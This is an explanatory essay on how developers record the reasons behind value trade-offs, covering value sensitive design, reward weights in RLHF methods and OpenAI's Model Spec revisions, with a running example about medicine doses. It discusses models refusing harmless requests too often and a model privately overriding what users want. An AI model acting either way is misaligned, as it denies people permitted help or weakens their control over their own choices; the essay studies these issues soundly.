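UrbanSim presents its results as indicators, such as population density or the ratio of car trips to bus trips. *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy* (Friedman, Borning and colleagues, 2008) describes how the UrbanSim team documented these indicators. Each had its own web page with a definition, advice on interpreting the results, the program code that calculated it, and test cases. The team kept these technical pages separate from opinions. It took the idea partly from the voters' pamphlet in Washington State, which prints an official description of each ballot measure followed by arguments from supporters and opponents.

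The opinions went on pages called Indicator Perspectives, where organizations could explain which indicators mattered most and how to read them. Three organizations took part. Northwest Environment Watch, an environmental group, argued against urban sprawl and chose population density and the share of people living in compact neighborhoods. King County's benchmark program raised many of the same concerns but presented them as adopted government policy, and it stated the outcome the county wanted for each indicator. The Washington Association of Realtors argued for more housing and chose indicators such as the area of vacant land available for building. All three asked the researchers to write a first draft from the organization's published material, then edited it or requested changes.

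The organizations could also recommend new indicators. The team added 13, for a total of 54. Before this, UrbanSim had no indicators of environmental impact, and its transport indicators existed only in a separate travel model. The team considered whether each recommendation filled a gap in coverage and whether it was practical, given limits such as cost and data. It didn't want to decide by majority vote alone, because an issue such as wheelchair access can be morally important even if it affects only a minority.

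Friedman and colleagues tested the pages with 20 Seattle residents, asking whether each part of the system would be acceptable as the only information UrbanSim provided about indicators. Between three and six people said yes for any single organization's perspective, four for the technical pages, and 11 for the whole system. This supports keeping opposing views side by side, though nearly half still weren't satisfied with the whole system. The participants were mostly well educated and weren't using the system to make a real decision.

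The researchers also found that 71% of those who gave an opinion considered the technical pages useful for advocating particular views, although they had expected people to see these pages as largely separate from advocacy. One participant said, "you have to have facts to advocate for a viewpoint". A developer could document its rule about medicines in the same way, with test cases on one page and the views of carers and pharmacists on others, but the choice of test cases would still favor some views over others.

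### Which values should prevail?

Critics often object that value sensitive design helps designers find and define values but doesn't tell them which should prevail. Brey (2009) describes it as an approach within computer science, not within ethics. Friedman and colleagues accept in their 2017 survey that how to balance competing values "is not obvious". Interviewing more stakeholders doesn't solve the problem, because people can care about things that have no moral merit. Van de Poel gives the example of people who find it important to treat others differently because of their race, and concludes that designers should examine stakeholders' values critically before adopting them.

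Borning and colleagues reply to this problem in two ways. They defend the values that a team builds into a system by appealing to the moral standing of those values. Hardly anyone would argue for an unfair simulation, and they report that nobody had challenged UrbanSim's commitment to fairness, accountability or democracy. They leave conflicts between stakeholders to a legitimate democratic process, in which people can use the simulation to argue for the policy they prefer. They admit that UrbanSim couldn't repair a fundamentally flawed process, and that in other projects economic and political power may override moral values. Even then, they hope that campaigners and public agencies can use the alternative designs the work produces.

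*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) supports grounding the choice of values in several ethical theories, because each encourages a different perspective on a technology. This should give designers more values to consider, but they would still have to rank them.

The democratic reply is convincing for UrbanSim because the simulation doesn't choose a policy. Elected officials choose one later, and voters can remove them. An AI assistant has to respond to the medicine request immediately, and any response favors some people over others. So developers can't leave the trade-off to a later political process, although they could consult the public before writing the rule.

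Designers can at least be open about whose values they followed. The 2017 survey recommends value source analysis, in which designers separately list the project's official values, their own personal values and those of stakeholders. The UrbanSim project had promised to treat environmental and economic values evenly, but its designers tended to favor the environment, so the team held regular design reviews to check for bias. In the medicine case, a developer worried about lawsuits would have to list that worry as its own interest and couldn't present it as concern for the person at risk.

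### Rejected options

Value sensitive design documents usually contain more about people than a QOC table does. They can record who holds a value, what that person said about it, and how the designers defined it. But they have no fixed place for the options the designers rejected. The hierarchy for the medicine case contains only the requirements for the leaflet answer, so unlike the QOC table, it doesn't show that the staff also considered refusing or how the two options compared.

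One method in the 2017 survey, called value dams and flows, does deal with rejected options. Designers first remove any option that even a small share of stakeholders, typically 7 to 10%, strongly object to (the dams), then favor the options that many stakeholders like (the flows). In a study of security for implanted heart devices, researchers showed patients rough models of possible solutions, such as a bracelet or a tattoo carrying the device's password, and ruled out those that patients found objectionable. If designers keep the results, they have a list of rejected options and the number of people who objected to each, and interviews would give them the reasons.

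This method might not work for the medicine case. One in ten carers could easily object strongly to a refusal, and one in ten relatives of people who have overdosed could object just as strongly to a full answer. Pharmacists might object to general remarks, and carers who had given a double dose might object to the leaflet answer. The method would then rule out all four options, and the developer would still have to choose one. The developer would do better to use value sensitive design to find the criteria and the people who hold them, and then compare all four options in a QOC table.

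### Model cards

A model card is a short document that describes a trained AI model's intended uses, performance and limitations. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) used value sensitive design to reorganize these cards. They examined the documentation of 240 popular AI projects and listed 217 pieces of information that a card could include. They sorted these into eight modules, such as "Data", "Model Use" and "Broader Implications", and linked each module to values such as transparency or accountability.

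Each piece of information is weighted by the share of the 240 projects that provide it, so something reported by 24 projects has a weight of 0.1. A module counts as sufficient when the weights of its completed fields add up to a set minimum. In the paper's worked example, a module with a maximum of 2.4 needs only 0.384, which a team can reach by filling in five fields.

In a pilot study, 23 developers and academics compared the new cards with existing documentation for three models. They found the new cards quicker to understand in 58 of their 62 judgments. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers didn't randomize the order of the tasks or of the two versions. The participants also build or study AI models, so we can't tell from their answers whether the cards would help a carer or a pharmacist.

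The new cards record mainly facts. Their example fields include data sources, computing resources, intended uses and test results, even though one of the project's 14 guiding principles is that documentation should rest on an explicit rationale. The "Ethical concerns" field comes closest to a place for reasons, but a developer could write "may give unsafe medical advice" there without mentioning that it chose the leaflet answer or what it gave up.

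The weights make this gap harder to close. Yang and colleagues state that a weight reflects how often projects report something and is "not a normative importance score", but they recommend that teams with little time fill in the fields with the highest weights first. If they added a field for the reasons behind a value trade-off, and none of the 240 projects had reported such reasons, its weight would be zero, and a developer could leave it blank without changing the module's score.

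## What is lost when a trade-off is stored as a reward weight?

The weights in those model cards score documentation. Developers also use weights in training to score an assistant's responses, where a single number, the reward weight, can set how much helpfulness counts against harmlessness. The weight specifies the trade-off exactly but doesn't record the reason for it.

### The weighted sum

Suppose one reward model scores each response for helpfulness, h, and another scores it for harmlessness, s, both from 0 to 1. The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

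R = w·h + (1 − w)·s

R is the reward and w is the weight on helpfulness. Say the full answer about the medicine scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and the limited answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.6, the totals are:

- full answer: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70
- limited answer: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62

Training then favors the full answer. The totals are equal at w = 0.5, so any weight above 0.5 gives the same choice and any weight below it favors the limited answer. Someone who saw only how the assistant handles this request could infer that the weight is probably above 0.5, but not whether it is 0.51 or 0.95. Seeing how it handles other requests would narrow the range but wouldn't reveal why anyone chose the number.

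Suppose two teams both choose a weight of 0.6. The first raised the weight because its model was refusing too many harmless requests. The second believes that adults are entitled to medical information even if a few people misuse it. Their training runs could be identical. A year later, refusals have fallen to a level that both teams accept. The first team now has grounds to lower the weight, but the second does not. New staff who inherit only the number can't tell whether they have grounds to lower it.

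The two reasons also lead to different conclusions if the company opens the assistant to 14-year-olds. Respect for adult autonomy doesn't support a weight of 0.6 for these users, but the model may refuse their harmless requests as often as it refused adults'.

Even the trade-off is hard to read from the weight alone, because the weight's effect depends on the scale of the scores. If engineers replace the helpfulness model with one whose scores are half as large, the full answer gets 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.43 and the limited answer gets 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.47. Training now favors the limited answer, although nobody has changed the weight or decided that carers should get less information.

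The effect also depends on how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for an ideal training run:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β·R)

A larger β lets the model move further from its starting point. The two totals in the medicine case differ by 0.08. With β at 10, training multiplies the odds of the full answer over the limited one by about 2.2. With β at 50, it multiplies them by about 55. Two developers who use the same weight and scores but different values of β could therefore produce assistants that behave very differently.

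### Preference models

In the basic version of preference training, developers never choose a weight. They fit a single reward model to raters' comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score of a response. Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being the rater's choice. As the gap between the scores grows, the chance for the higher-scoring response rises towards 100%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices.

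If 70 of 100 raters prefer the limited answer to the full one, the limited answer's score should be higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all 70 were afraid of overdoses or 40 were afraid of overdoses and 30 thought the full answer was too long. The reasons matter to a developer who is thinking of shortening the full answer, since that might win over the 30 who thought it was too long but none of those who were afraid of overdoses. But the comparisons don't record raters' reasons, so the reward model cannot learn them.

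Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. One of their examples is an Anthropic dataset in two parts. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in one part, and the response that did not go along with a harmful request in the other. A developer who trains one reward model on both parts merges the answers to two different questions. The proportion of comparisons from each part then works much like an unrecorded weight.

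They also proved that this kind of training ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, given enough data and a model that can give any response any score. A response's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another response. Suppose 55% of raters rank the full answer first, the limited answer second and a refusal last. The other 45% rank the limited answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

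| Response | Preferred to the full answer | Preferred to the limited answer | Preferred to the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Limited answer | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The limited answer gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the full answer to it. If the developers had left refusals out of the comparisons, the full answer would have won by 55% to 45%. It would also have won if they had kept only the majority's choice for each pair, which Halpern and colleagues report is common practice. That step changes the voting rule to one that counts pairwise wins, and the full answer wins both of its contests. In this example, either the choice of responses to compare or the handling of split votes decides what the assistant tells the carer, though an engineer could easily see both as technical details.

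A reasonable argument for the Borda count is that it favors compromises that few people strongly dislike. Critics reply that it rewards bland responses. But a developer can cite compromise as its reason only if it knew it was using the Borda count and wanted that result.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' partial remedy is to train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one. On the Anthropic data, this method detected the hidden context and showed more uncertainty where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A developer could use it to find the responses that raters disagree about, but would still have to ask the raters why they disagree.

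### Thresholds and constraints

Developers can keep more information by collecting separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. Meta did this in 2023 for its Llama 2 chat models and trained a reward model on each set. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's paper on these models, explains that the tension between the two objectives might confuse a single reward model. Meta combined the scores with a rule instead of a weight:

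- R = s, if the prompt had a safety tag or if s was below 0.15
- R = h, otherwise

If the medicine scores were on Meta's scale, both answers would clear the threshold. Without a safety tag on the prompt, only helpfulness would count, and the full answer would win by 0.9 to 0.5. With a tag, only safety would count, so the limited answer would beat the full one by 0.8 to 0.4, and a refusal with a perfect safety score would beat both. The trade-off depends on whether someone at Meta thought the prompt might draw out an unsafe response.

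Meta justifies the threshold of 0.15 with two test results. Of the responses that scored below it, 89% were unsafe, and it caught 55% of all the unsafe responses in the test set. Where it reports these results, Meta doesn't explain why it was willing to miss the other 45% in order to have few false alarms.

Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) argue in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* that choosing such a threshold is a value judgment. Their advice is mainly for US national security agencies, but one of their examples is medical. A system that recommends treatment can miss an illness, which delays treatment, or detect one that isn't there, which leads to dangerous and unnecessary treatment. Moving the threshold makes one mistake rarer and the other more common, and test results can't determine which is worse.

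*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a method that replaces the threshold with a limit on average harm. Its developers also asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Raters agreed with one another on 69% of the helpfulness judgments and 67% of the safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The team trained a cost model on the harm judgments, with positive scores for harmful responses and negative scores for harmless ones. It then set this goal for training:

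maximize average helpfulness, subject to: average cost + d ≤ 0

The developers choose d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. During training, an algorithm multiplies the cost by a number, λ (lambda), and subtracts the result from the helpfulness score. The algorithm raises λ when the model breaks the limit and lowers λ when the model is within the limit.

The team let λ vary, according to its paper, because a fixed weight can overemphasize one objective at the expense of the other. It tested seven fixed cost weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights had this effect, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still gave worse results than the learned multiplier. After three rounds of training with the full method, the share of harmful responses on the team's evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. These results are good evidence for the method, but because λ is learned, nobody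 chose its final value. A reader has to look for the value judgment in d and the raters' instructions instead.

The paper's main text explains that d controls the probability of harmful responses, but gives no reason for choosing a particular value. The instructions are more informative, because they allowed raters to mark a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including self-harm and drug abuse. A strict rater might mark even the limited answer about the medicine as unsafe because it states the maximum dose.

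The limit also contains a value judgment that the team presents as a technical step. The team first wrote the limit to apply to every response, but reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so they limited the average instead. Very safe answers to some people can then make up for a harmful answer to someone else. Most people would want a justification for allowing this if the harmful answer led to an overdose.

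Later researchers have mostly worked on how to enforce the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions one method that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and presents another that leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes its response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a fixed penalty, describes d in the original method only as "a predefined safety threshold". A stronger guarantee that a model stays within the limit is useful, but it doesn't explain why the limit was set at that value.

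### Multiplying the scores

For the safe-completions training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues combined the two scores by multiplying them:

R = h·s

With the medicine scores, the full answer gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the limited answer gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Training would favor the limited answer, whereas the weighted sum with w = 0.6 favored the full one.

Yuan and colleagues give a clearer reason for this formula than Meta gave for its threshold. They wanted a response to earn a high reward only if it was both helpful and safe, so a completely unsafe response gets zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets very little. They count a response as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it supports the user's underlying goals by offering safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The model can therefore still earn a reward through indirect help when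 a direct answer would lose too much reward for being unsafe.

This explains why OpenAI multiplied the scores, but it doesn't fully settle how much each score should count. The formula implicitly weights the two scores equally by giving each an exponent of 1. If OpenAI had squared the helpfulness score, the full answer would have scored higher, 0.32 to 0.20. OpenAI doesn't discuss the choice of exponents in its account of the formula.

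The outcome also depends on how the safety model grades mild violations. If it gave the full answer 0.45 instead of 0.4, the full answer would win by 0.405 to 0.40. This is less of a concern because the safety model grades responses against OpenAI's written policy, where a reader can at least look for the reason the full answer loses points.

In a controlled experiment, OpenAI compared a model trained this way with one trained to either comply or refuse. External reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the other model, and found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Because the two models differed in their whole approach to safety training, the experiment supports safe-completion training but doesn't show that multiplication is better than a weighted sum.

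### Weighted rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, each with its own weight. A judge, usually another language model, checks which criteria a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each training question in medicine and science. One of their reward formulas is:

R = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

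The model that wrote each rubric also labeled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A response earns the 0.9 for a Pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes.

A rubric for the medicine case might have three criteria: the response states the leaflet's doses (Essential, weight 1.0), suggests calling a pharmacist (Optional, 0.3), and avoids describing the effects of larger doses (Pitfall, 0.9). The limited answer meets all three and scores 1. A full answer that mentions the pharmacist scores 1.3/2.2, or 0.59, and a refusal that mentions the pharmacist scores 1.2/2.2, or 0.55. The assistant therefore learns to prefer the full answer to the refusal because the Essential weight is 0.1 higher than the Pitfall weight. If both weights were 1.0, the two responses would tie. Gunjal and colleagues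 say they assigned the weights by hand, but they don't explain this difference where they list them.

The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. They concluded that explicit weights are easier to interpret but can be brittle and difficult to tune. With a single rating, the judge decides how much each criterion counts, so a developer may have to choose between better results and a trade-off that people can inspect.

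Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, used rubrics to train agents, which are models that act through software tools. They set different weights for three types of request:

| What the weight applies to | Benign request | Sensitive request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Safe final response | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Safe choice of tools | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
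| Safe inputs to tools | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

A sensitive request is a legitimate one in a high-risk area. The medicine request would be sensitive if the person is a carer, but if the staff classed it as harmful, helpfulness would not count at all. As with Meta's safety tags, whoever classifies the request settles much of the trade-off.

Loye and colleagues justify using fixed weights by comparing them with weights that a language model generated for each request. Safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights, and usefulness scores were roughly equal. The fixed weights were also simpler and easier to reproduce. These are sensible reasons to fix the weights, but they don't explain why a safe final response should count for 1.5 and helpfulness for 2.5 when a request is sensitive.

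Other researchers have a language model set the weights. In *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o assigns a weight to every criterion once, before training, and the researchers store the weights with the training data. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead ask a model to compare every pair of criteria for a given request and choose the more important one, with a brief reason. If the model chooses the same criterion when the order of the pair is reversed, the researchers represent that preference with a fixed ratio, whether the criterion is slightly or vastly more important. With a ratio of 2, three criteria in clear order of importance get weights of about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20.

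This method uses the reasons when the comparisons are too inconsistent, for example because the model has ranked three criteria in a circle. The model then receives its earlier judgments and reasons and compares every pair again. But only the final weights enter the reward. A developer who saved the reasons would have an explanation for each comparison, which is more than most of these methods produce. Those explanations would come from the language model, though, so the developer would still have to say whether they agreed.

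*MetaRubric* (2026) comes closest to solving the problem of the two teams. Each criterion's weight has two parts:

weight = base weight × e^τ

The base weight depends on how serious the criterion is, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication". The adjustment, τ, changes during training to put more emphasis on criteria the model keeps failing. The paper's principle is "Reweighting should change emphasis, not what the rubric values." With a similar split, the team correcting refusals could store its 0.6 as a base weight of 0.5 with a temporary τ of about 0.18, because 0.5 × e^0.18 is about 0.6. The team that cares about autonomy would store a base weight of 0.6 and no adjustment. New staff could then see which part they might safely remove, although they still wouldn't know why the base weight was 0.6.

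### The case for weights

One advantage of weights over written reasons is that they are exact. If a colleague suggests lowering w from 0.6 to 0.55, the staff can calculate before any training which responses would change rank. The two answers about the medicine would keep their order, because their totals are equal at 0.5 and both weights are above that. The staff could not calculate this from an instruction to "lean slightly more towards safety".

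Developers can also test what a weight does, as the *Safe RLHF* experiments did with seven fixed weights. Loye and colleagues removed each part of their rubric in turn and retrained the model. Its safety score fell by 12 points without the criteria for a safe final response, and its usefulness score fell by about 2 points without the helpfulness criteria. This showed that both parts affected the model's behavior, which is hard to show for a paragraph in a policy document.

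The strongest argument for storing trade-offs as weights is that training uses the weights. A company can publish a statement supporting adult autonomy and still train its assistant with w = 0.4. An auditor could discover this from the weight, the scores and the formula, but not from the statement alone. Training can also use written policies directly, as in deliberative alignment, but many written reasons are never used this way.

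This argument depends on the auditor having all three. As the examples above show, the same weight can favor different answers when the scores change. The scores are also uncertain, so even a precise-looking weight like 0.6 is applied to estimates. In the *Safe RLHF* project, the reward model trained on data from all three rounds agreed with raters on about 74% of test comparisons, and the cost model trained on the same rounds agreed on about 70%. Still, a visible weight is better than a trade-off hidden in preference data, because people can see that someone made a choice and ask about it.

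### Attaching a reason to a weight

Some of these methods preserve part of a reason, always by attaching a verbal label to a weight. A reader learns more from "Contraindication" than from a large number, and more from "Pitfall" than from 0.9. Without such labels, people can calculate what a weight does but not what it is for. The two teams' successors would have this problem even if the weights were recorded to more decimal places.

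Horvitz and colleagues recommend that developers document value considerations when they assign weights to a system's goals, and record which trade-offs they made and why. They also advise developers to consider whether a new context requires different weights, and to have suitable experts review the documentation, perhaps at regular intervals. Reward Reports, a proposed format for documenting what developers train a system to optimize, would give them a standard place to keep this record.

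Even a short note would have helped the two teams. One could have written, "0.6, to correct excessive refusals; review when refusals fall." The other could have written, "0.6, because adults are entitled to medical information; review before offering the assistant to children." The notes also need to identify the reward models and the formula, because 0.6 can represent a different trade-off after an engineer replaces a model or the formula.

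## How far do published specifications state the reasons for their trade-offs?

A specification can give much fuller explanations than the short notes the two teams needed. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises to be transparent with ChatGPT users about the "important rules and reasons" behind its models' behavior. It gives its reasons most fully where it explains how the document works. On requests that could cause harm, it states the conflicting values and its decision, but doesn't describe an option it rejected there. Anthropic relies more on explanation and less on rules, which can make its reasons harder to connect to a particular decision.

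### Instructions and commentary

The overview in the October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec explains the company's goals and its approach to trade-offs, mainly for human readers. The main body contains instructions to the model and separate blocks of commentary. *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, similarly includes a note after the rule that the model should not promote or engage in illegal activity.

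In March 2026, OpenAI explained why it separates its own goals from the instructions it gives its models. The company wants to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow the chain of command, its ranking of instructions by authority, even when some people disagree with the result. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

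The separation also lets editors correct an explanation without changing what the model should do. But if someone changes a rule and forgets to update the comment beside it, the two become inconsistent, as an IBIS network and a QOC table can.

One of the best-explained decisions in the overview is to include defaults, which are instructions that apply until a user or developer asks for something else. The assistant could instead work out each answer from broader principles, but OpenAI rejects this because it is impractical to do on the fly and makes behavior less predictable. Developers can still remove or adapt the written defaults. A reader could turn this passage into a QOC diagram with two options and three criteria without guessing.

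OpenAI also explains that it gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be less competitive in an open market. Because OpenAI states this prediction, a critic can challenge it. Suppose a health insurer builds an app on OpenAI's model and tells the model never to discuss doses. A carer who could use another app might switch, as OpenAI expects, but a carer whose insurer offers only this one could not.

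Some of the stated reasons are commercial. OpenAI says it hides its models' chains of thought partly because they may contain content that breaks its policies, and partly "for competitive reasons". A developer worried about lawsuits over the medicine rule could state that worry just as openly.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the February 2025 version as fully covering "all the reasons we intend for our models to refuse" requests. The word "reasons" can mislead here, because it refers to the conditions under which a model should refuse, which are part of the rule. A developer could publish a complete list of these conditions without explaining why any of them is on it.

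### The rule on harmful instructions

The overview has a rule close to the medicine case. Under the heading of harmful instructions, OpenAI warns that the assistant might cause harm just by doing what someone asks, and its first example is giving self-harm instructions. OpenAI's rule is that the model should obey users and developers unless their instructions fall into specific categories that require a refusal or a safe completion. The table sorts what OpenAI published about this rule into the elements of QOC.

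| QOC element | In the 2025 overview | In the March 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How should the assistant respond when a user wants help harming another person? | |
| Criteria | Helpfulness and freedom for users; little harm | Human autonomy and intellectual freedom |
| Chosen option | Obey, except in specific categories | Obey the chain of command |
| Rejected options | None stated beside the rule | A model that obeys only what OpenAI considers good for society |
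| Arguments | The two criteria conflict directly | OpenAI would be judging morality very broadly |
| Assessments | None | Only of the rejected option |

The question and the criteria are clear, unlike those in most of the reward formulas in the previous section. The main gap is in the assessments. The overview doesn't compare the chosen rule with a stricter or looser one, so a reader can't tell how much harm OpenAI was willing to accept for a given amount of freedom. Later sections of the Spec define the categories, but staff who inherited only this passage would know that the carer and the person at risk both matter without knowing much about how to choose between them.

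OpenAI writes that the relative importance of its goals is hard to articulate in a document like the Model Spec, and it offers the Spec's specific instructions as a template for balancing them. Readers must therefore infer the ranking from individual decisions, which is as unreliable as inferring a reward weight from an assistant's answers.

Under another rule in the overview, the model should "default to inaction" when two root-level rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, conflict. OpenAI gives no reason next to this rule. It may have thought that people can usually recover from a refusal but not from a harmful answer, or that a company is more responsible for what its model does than for what it fails to do. If carers who get no answer start to guess at doses, the first reason becomes weaker, because a wrong guess can't always be undone, but the second is unaffected.

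### How OpenAI writes the Spec

Some of the missing reasons may exist inside OpenAI. According to the company, any employee can comment on the Spec or propose changes, and a broad group from different departments approves the final updates. OpenAI describes much of the writing as translation, in which staff make existing work on behavior, safety and policy simpler and more consistent while trying to preserve its intent. Rejected options are easier to lose than the intent, since a text can be faithful to a policy without mentioning them.

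The Spec's writers have probably written down much of what a QOC record needs by the time they have stated a trade-off precisely enough to agree on it. But the published Spec isn't meant to cover every internal policy distinction, so when a reason is missing, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI chose not to publish it or never wrote it down.

OpenAI's standards for a good specification encourage some kinds of explanation. OpenAI wants the text to sharpen disagreements instead of hiding them behind agreeable language, and to point out conflicts between rules where practical. Its example is the conflict between honesty and warmth, where the assistant should be polite but not tell white lies, because these could amount to flattery and be against the user's interests. This passage contains two values, a rejected option and an argument, so it is a better record than the one for harmful instructions.

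The company judges the Spec by three criteria. First, people should be able to predict behavior from the text and point to the relevant part when a model surprises them. Second, staff should be able to use it for tests and decisions. Third, they should be able to revise it as they learn. A list of rules without reasons could meet the first two criteria, but reasons matter more for revision, as the medicine case showed.

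### What the version history shows

OpenAI's public *Model Release Notes* cover four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, with reasons of varying length.

| Update | Change | Reason in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Root rules rank above system rules | To make clear which parts nobody can override in a conversation |
| September 2025 | Safe completions replace the old style of refusal | Answers near safety limits should be more helpful and transparent |
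| December 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Teens benefit from clearer boundaries and stronger real-world support |
| August 2026 | OpenAI removes guidance written for models that did not reason before answering | The guidance was outdated |

Most of these reasons describe an expected benefit, and the notes contain much less about drawbacks. A 16-year-old who looks after a sick parent might need information about the parent's medicine as much as an adult would, but the note on teenagers doesn't cover what they might lose from tighter limits. The note on safe completions is also much less detailed than the rationale that Yuan and colleagues published.

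Published notes may explain why a rule was added but not why it was later changed. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle called "Control and communicate side effects", which says that an assistant acting through software should avoid irreversible actions where it can and tell the user about them. The notes connect the principle to the release of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could take actions in the world. In October 2026, OpenAI moved the principle from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. The changelog entry, as Mowshowitz quotes it, records the new level but gives no reason for the change.

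He regretted the move, although according to the AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. If so, OpenAI may only have been tidying the text. Or it may have wanted to give users more freedom, or thought that a new root-level rule gave enough protection. That rule requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Suppose an agent later deletes a user's files and an editor wants to restore the old level. Doing so would sacrifice nothing if OpenAI was only tidying the text, but if OpenAI wanted to give users more freedom, the editor would be reversing a value trade-off, possibly without knowing it.

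It is also hard to trace changes to outside criticism. In its September 2025 notes, OpenAI credits several improvements to public input but doesn't match specific comments to changes. If a pharmacist had objected to the medicine rule and it later changed, such a note wouldn't show whether the objection was the reason.

### The five values of October 2026

OpenAI gave a general reason for reorganizing its Model Spec in the October 29, 2026 version. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models increasingly take consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also includes clearer explanations of existing principles.

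In one passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI explains a trade-off in a few lines. It objects to a model that follows instructions only literally, because the model would fail in the cases people had not foreseen, where they need its abilities most. It also objects to a model that privately decides what someone really wants, because this could be paternalistic and would weaken people's control over their own choices. The model, which the new version calls GPT, should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help the user reflect. It should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as a decision they have already made.

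In QOC terms, this passage has three options, arguments against two of them, and criteria for choosing among them. The instruction comes right after the explanation, so the reason is easy to find. The passage's examples, such as a user who might regret sending an angry email, are easier than the medicine case. Someone planning an overdose might also change their mind on reflection, but the harm from letting them decide first is far greater. The reasons in the passage support helping people reflect, but they don't determine how much information the assistant should give in the meantime.

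OpenAI also retired most of its style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects to how the company classified some of what it cut. Loving humanity and being curious each used to have a whole section, and traces of both remain, but he argues that loving humanity was never a matter of style. If that section stated a value, OpenAI gave up some of the value, and later readers will find the decision recorded as an editorial change. OpenAI could reply that care, the fifth of the new values, includes much of what the section described. Stating this in the specification would let readers judge for themselves.

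The new list of risks creates a smaller problem of the same kind. The old version separated misaligned goals, such as misunderstanding a task, from execution errors, such as giving a wrong dose. The new one groups both under failures that originate with the model. It still lists harmful user instructions separately, so it keeps the distinction that mattered most in the medicine case, between preventing errors and preventing overdoses. But miscalculating a child's dose needs a different remedy from assuming the patient is an adult, and Mowshowitz would have kept that distinction too.

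Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance the new version strikes. People can answer more usefully where the text gives a reason for that balance.

### Examples and hard cases

The examples in the Spec record some rejected options. OpenAI says most of them pair a response that follows the Spec with one that breaks it. In one example, a user asks for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved response starts on the plan, while the rejected one tells the user to address the ethical concerns first. OpenAI labels the rejected response as putting too much emphasis on having to justify the business, and uses the example to illustrate intellectual freedom and being non-judgmental. The example therefore shows what OpenAI rejected and which values counted against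 it, but not how OpenAI weighed those values against the harm from tobacco.

OpenAI wants the examples in its specification to use hard prompts near a decision boundary, show difficult conflicts, and resolve them clearly. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples fail to do this. His main new criticism of the October 2026 version is that they have "overdetermined answers", meaning several considerations all support the same response. Such examples don't teach the model or a reader what to do when the considerations conflict.

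In QOC terms, the approved response in an overdetermined example has a plus under every criterion, and the rejected one has mostly minuses. Choosing the approved response sacrifices nothing, so the example doesn't record a trade-off. A medicine example would be overdetermined if the user announced a plan to take an overdose. A more useful example would contain the original request, with no reason given, and the leaflet answer as the approved response. The full answer and the refusal would both be rejected responses, each with a note on which value it sacrificed too much of.

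Mowshowitz is one reader, and he also considers most of the line edits improvements. Easy examples can show a new reader what a rule is about. But OpenAI includes only a few examples and chooses them for how informative they are, so an easy one may take the place of a hard one.

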